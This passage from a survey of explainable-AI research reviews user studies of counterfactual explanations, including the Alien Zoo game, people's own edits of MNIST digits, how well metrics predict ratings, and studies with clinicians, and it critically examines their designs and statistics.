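When a method relies on a second model to make counterfactuals realistic, their realism also depends on how good that model is. The draft illustrates this with REVISE trying to turn an 8 into a 3. The result is convincing with a well-trained autoencoder, but with a poorly trained one the search fails to produce a plausible 3 because the autoencoder cannot generate one.

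## Studies of how people judge and use counterfactuals

User studies can provide independent evidence of whether a metric measures quality, but they measure two different outcomes. Some record people's opinions of an explanation, such as whether it is satisfying or makes them trust the model, while others test what people can do after seeing it, such as predicting the model's next decision.

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, worry that explanations can make people more satisfied with a system without giving them any insight into it. They review earlier studies that tested people's performance. Warren and colleagues found that counterfactuals helped people predict a simulated app's advice on drink-driving. Van der Waa and colleagues used a simulated app that advised diabetics on insulin, and found that people's predictions were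 no more accurate with counterfactuals than with no explanation. People also followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

Most explanation methods have not been tested with people. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 117 papers on counterfactuals and found user studies in 36. Only 25 papers tested a specific method with people, and only 7 compared one method with another. Many of the studies were also too small. One study, which Delaney and colleagues criticise, divided 20 machine-learning experts among ten conditions, so the result for each type of explanation came from two people who each saw five test images.

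Keane and colleagues knew of no user study that showed which distance measure best matches people's sense of how close two cases are. Evidence on sparsity was also limited, since most user studies had shown people counterfactuals that changed a single feature. When Förster and colleagues varied the number of changed features, people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes higher than those with one.

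### The Alien Zoo

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether realistic counterfactuals help people learn how a system works. In their online game, the Alien Zoo, players feed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grows on a good diet and shrinks on a bad one. The game starts with 10 aliens and lasts 12 rounds. After every second round, players see their last two choices, each with a counterfactual diet that would have worked better.

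The researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group saw the closest counterfactual diets, while the other saw "computationally plausible" ones, which had to be diets from the model's training data. The researchers excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers, which left 40 people in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

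They expected the plausible group to learn more, but the closest group ended up with larger packs. The difference was significant in the last two rounds (0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations) but not when averaged over the whole game. Part of the late gap may come from the scoring, because each round multiplies the pack by a growth rate between 0 and 2, so small advantages compound. Over 12 rounds, a pack of 10 aliens grows to 89 at a rate of 1.2 but only 31 at 1.1. The closest group fed its aliens better, but it was not necessarily still learning faster at the end.

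No other measure showed a significant difference between the groups. Both groups took about the same time to choose a diet. When asked which plants mattered, the closest group got an average of 2.85 answers right and the plausible group 3.21. They also rated the feedback as similarly helpful, at 3.70 and 3.64, so researchers who asked only for opinions would have found no difference between the two types of counterfactual.

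The closest counterfactuals might have helped because they changed fewer plants that had no effect in the game. Plant 2 made the pack grow, but only if the diet also had one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect. Suppose a player chooses 3, 5, 0, 3 and 2 leaves of the five plants. Removing one leaf of plant 4 is enough to make the pack grow, and a counterfactual with only that change (an L1 distance of 1) shows the player that plant 4 matters. If that diet is missing from the training data, the plausible counterfactual might be 2, 5, 1, 2 and 2, which also changes two irrelevant plants. Point B in the loan example similarly includes a needless change to savings.

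The way the study imposed plausibility also limits what it can show about realism. The full dataset contained every possible diet equally often, so no diet was more typical than another. The researchers trained the model on a random sample covering at most a third of these diets so that the closest and the plausible counterfactuals would differ. A diet was therefore "implausible" only because the sample missed it. In the loan data, by contrast, an average income with very low savings is unusual because the two features are correlated. The experiment shows that restricting counterfactuals to recorded examples can make learning harder, but it doesn't show whether people learn less from counterfactuals that respect real correlations.

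Kuhl and colleagues point to the abstract setting. A newcomer to the alien world has no idea what aliens normally eat, so every diet seems equally likely. Psychologists also call an alternative plausible when it differs little from what happened, so the closest counterfactuals may have seemed more plausible in that sense. The researchers add that a near miss may motivate people to improve, and that larger differences may be harder to take in. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

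### Counterfactuals that people made themselves

Delaney and colleagues instead asked people to make counterfactuals. They trained a neural network on the MNIST digits and picked 50 of the 107 test images it misclassified. For each image, they told participants the network's label and the correct one, for example that the network had labelled a 5 as a 3. Participants then drew or erased parts of the image to help the network label it correctly.

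The participants were 42 computer science students in two groups of 21. One group could make any changes, while the other had to make the smallest changes needed. Five more people took part in a pilot with 30 images from QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches of objects such as helicopters and pizzas. The researchers ran four explanation methods on the same images: Wachter's search, CEM, Proto and REVISE.

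People made much larger changes to the digits than Wachter's search, CEM and Proto did, and only REVISE had a higher L1 distance than people. Asking people for the smallest possible change reduced their L1 distance, but it stayed well above that of the three methods. People's changes also had a recognisable meaning. For example, when the network mistook a sketch of a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the methods that produced a counterfactual altered a few pixels almost invisibly.

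These human-made images also provide a test for realism scores. The table shows the results for the digits. "Confidence" is the average probability the network assigned to the correct class over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. In this version of the LOF score, higher means more typical.

| Source of the counterfactuals | Confidence | IM1 (lower is better) | LOF score (higher is better) |
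|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Wachter | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Proto | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 |

IM1 ranks the human-made images first, but only by 0.02. LOF ranks REVISE's images far ahead of the human-made ones, although the network was least confident about REVISE's. On the QuickDraw sketches, REVISE also had a slightly better IM1 than people did (0.99 against 1.02), but it failed to produce a counterfactual for many of them. If the human-made images are the standard, neither score identifies them reliably.

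Each human result is for the average of all the participants' edited versions of an image, not an individual drawing. Averaging blurs the differences between drawings, which makes the IM1 and LOF results harder to interpret. It cannot explain the large distances, because the distance from the original to an average image is never greater than the average distance to the individual drawings. The participants' own changes were therefore, on average, at least as large as the reported ones.

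Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to typical members of the target class. But they observed how people edit images, and the images people make may differ from those they like to receive or learn from. The instruction to help the program also encourages people to make the digit as clear as possible. Even those who tried to make the smallest change had to guess how much change would be enough, because the editing tool only let them draw, erase and start again.

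These findings can be reconciled with the Alien Zoo. A change of one leaf is easy to see and may reveal the rule, whereas the smallest change to an image is often invisible. The students also knew what a 5 looks like, but the players had no idea what aliens typically eat. In a later version of their paper, Delaney and colleagues use "explanation goals" to explain why human and machine counterfactuals differ. Goals differed between these two studies as well, since the students wanted to make a digit recognisable and the players wanted to discover which plants mattered. Small changes may therefore suit people who are working out a rule from meaningful features, and typical examples may suit those who need to recognise a class. This is still a hypothesis, because neither study varied the goal, the type of data and people's prior knowledge separately.

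### Do the metrics predict people's ratings?

Liedeker and colleagues made the most direct comparison of metrics with people's opinions. They used Proto to generate counterfactuals for three datasets, which cover mushroom toxicity, obesity levels and heart disease. They selected 85 of these counterfactuals and had 167 people recruited online rate 12 each, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

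Participants said whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. The answers were closely related, so the researchers averaged them into an overall rating. They compared this with seven metrics:

- the number of changed features
- the L1 distance
- the average distance to the five nearest training examples
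- the diversity of the changed features, meaning how unrelated they are to one another
- an oracle score, which multiplies the probabilities that two different classifiers give the target class
- completeness, which is how much of the importance of the model's top five features belongs to features that the counterfactual changes
- the trust score.

Despite its name, the trust score doesn't measure whether people trust anything. It is

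$$\text{trust score}(x')=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{pred}}}$$

where d_pred is the average L1 distance from the counterfactual to the three nearest training examples of the class that the model assigns to it, and d_other is the same average for the nearest other class. If these distances are 2 and 3, the trust score is 1.5. In the loan example, A, B and C would all score about 1, because approved and refused applicants are about equally close to any point on the decision boundary.

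Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating, at 0.307, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The correlations for the other six metrics were all below 0.1 in absolute value.

It is unclear whether people liked counterfactuals with high trust scores more or less. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the paper does not mention reversing it. Without a reversal, a positive correlation means that counterfactuals with higher trust scores got worse ratings, but Liedeker and colleagues interpret their results as if higher ratings were better. Understandability had the lowest average of the five questions, 1.87. If higher meant better, people would have found the explanations hard to understand, which seems unlikely for short tables with the changes highlighted. This suggests, but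 does not prove, that the scale was not reversed. The strength of the correlation is the same either way.

The correlations also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, several metrics, including L1 distance and the number of changed features, correlated negatively with some of the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). The researchers interpret this as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, but on an unreversed scale it would mean the opposite preference. For obesity, most of the correlations were positive. Diversity, for example, correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity, so the two partly cancel out in the overall figure. For heart disease, none of the correlations was significant.

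Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven metrics, using five types of statistical model. They measured accuracy by R² on counterfactuals not used to fit the model. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average rating, and a negative value is worse. The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best type overall. In the example they examine most closely, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best random forest used three metrics and reached an R² of 0.33. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

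These failures are weaker evidence against the metrics than they seem. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, a model with seven inputs can easily fit noise, even if every input is useful. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation within one dataset only if the true correlation was at least 0.5. With all 85 counterfactuals combined, it would miss a true correlation of 0.2 more than half the time. Individual participants also agreed little with each other, and inconsistent ratings are hard for any metric to predict.

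All the counterfactuals came from Proto, which is designed to keep changes small and move towards typical examples. If they differed little in realism, even a good realism score would have explained little of the difference in people's ratings. The study therefore shows that the metrics poorly predict which of Proto's counterfactuals lay people will rate highly, but it doesn't test whether the metrics can distinguish a sensible counterfactual from an adversarial example.

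### People disagree about which changes are easy

Asking people to choose between two counterfactuals avoids the problem of rating scales. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 online participants 20 imaginary loan refusals and asked them to choose between two ways to get approval for each. The researchers compared L1 distance, where each change is divided by the feature's range, with a version that gave more weight to changes they considered difficult. They used only pairs where the two distances ranked the options differently.

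Participants chose the option with the lower plain L1 distance 63.81% of the time, and the one with the lower weighted distance 36.29% of the time. Plain L1 predicted their choices better than guessing, and the weighting, which was meant to account for difficulty, made the predictions worse. The result may not apply to ordinary pairs, because the researchers selected pairs on which the two distances disagreed.

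The participants' comments suggest why the weights failed. One participant would rather move from the private sector to a government job than borrow less money, a preference the weights did not reflect, and others ranked the possible changes in different orders. Participants also rejected some options because a single change was too large, regardless of the total distance.

Choudhury and colleagues then studied 41 people over two days. They used each person's choices to estimate how difficult that person found each change, and allowed for limits beyond which the person would reject a change. The model predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy. This supports measuring effort by distance, but only with weights fitted to the individual. A benchmark that compares explanation methods on thousands of records doesn't have this information about the people in them. The participants were also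 choosing between imaginary tasks, so the study doesn't show whether they would find the changes as easy in practice.

### Studies with clinicians

Specialists can notice faults that lay people would miss. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025), six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers looked at sets of three retinal photographs. Two were real and one was a counterfactual, made by adding or removing signs of diabetic eye disease. They had to find the counterfactual, much like a classifier that separates counterfactuals from real data.

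Participants correctly identified counterfactuals from the researchers' new method 36.3% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The method uses a diffusion model to generate realistic images. For an older method, the ophthalmologists were right 90.4% of the time and the AI researchers 80.6%. With another type of eye scan, experts identified the new method's counterfactuals more often than chance.

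Ilanchezian and colleagues also tested whether the changes made medical sense. Five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real photographs and 20 counterfactuals showed disease serious enough for a referral. They were right for 81% of the real images and 78% of the counterfactuals. However, the researchers had chosen only counterfactuals that more than five people in the first test had judged to be real. The sample was also small, and the confidence interval for accuracy on counterfactuals extends down to about 64%.

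Ratings of realism need real images for comparison. Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, used counterfactual mammograms with the lesions removed as extra training data for classifiers. A radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 of these and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were real. The counterfactuals often got only 2 or 3 out of 5 for realism, but so did the real images. The radiologist criticised the quality of the original dataset, including its low contrast. Without the real mammograms, the researchers might have blamed their method for all of these faults.

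A larger study, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), measured both opinions and behaviour. The researchers showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic cases in which a model predicted that a hospital patient was at high risk of deteriorating. Each case came with a counterfactual, a set of rules, and an attribution explanation, which gives every feature an importance score. On a scale from −2 to 2, clinicians agreed slightly that the counterfactuals increased their trust in the model (0.37) and their understanding of it (0.55). Attributions scored higher, at 0.54 for trust and 0.74 for understanding.

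The clinicians also ranked the five most important signs of risk before and after each explanation. Counterfactuals changed an average of 0.54 rankings, and attributions changed an average of 0.81. When Brown and colleagues later asked how much counterfactuals had influenced the clinicians, the average answer was not significantly different from neutral, although some of their rankings had changed. The study did not test whether the new rankings were better or whether the clinicians would make better decisions about patients.

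To test whether an explanation improves people's decisions, a study has to compare decisions made with and without it. The survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) describes such a study of a related type of explanation, which compares an image with typical examples. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the explanations made them more confident but did not significantly reduce their errors further, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without them.

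### A convincing explanation can misdescribe the model

People who rate an explanation usually don't know how the model works, so they judge it by what they know about the subject. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) reports that experts reviewing counterfactuals for heart attacks expected the changes to appear in the recordings that correspond to the damaged part of the heart. This is a reasonable test of medical plausibility, but experts who apply it might give a poor rating to a counterfactual that faithfully reveals a model's reliance on something irrelevant.

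When the researchers used only their ordinary classifier to guide the diffusion model, the retinal counterfactuals often looked much like the originals, and the added lesions were hardly noticeable. To get convincing lesions, they also used a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples. As with REVISE, the realism therefore doesn't show that the ordinary classifier had learned what such lesions look like. This matters less for training doctors or educating patients, which the researchers also had in mind.

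Explanations can also hide a fault that people would object to. Keane and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations that left out sensitive features such as race and gender could mislead people into trusting a model more.

Asking people to predict the model's decisions can reveal such misunderstandings, but only if the test includes the right cases. In the loan example, someone who has seen B might think that both income and savings must reach the average, although the model uses only income. They would still predict the decision correctly for about 90% of randomly chosen applicants, because people with high incomes usually have high savings too. They would be wrong only about applicants with income above the threshold and below-average savings, so a good test would include many of these applicants.
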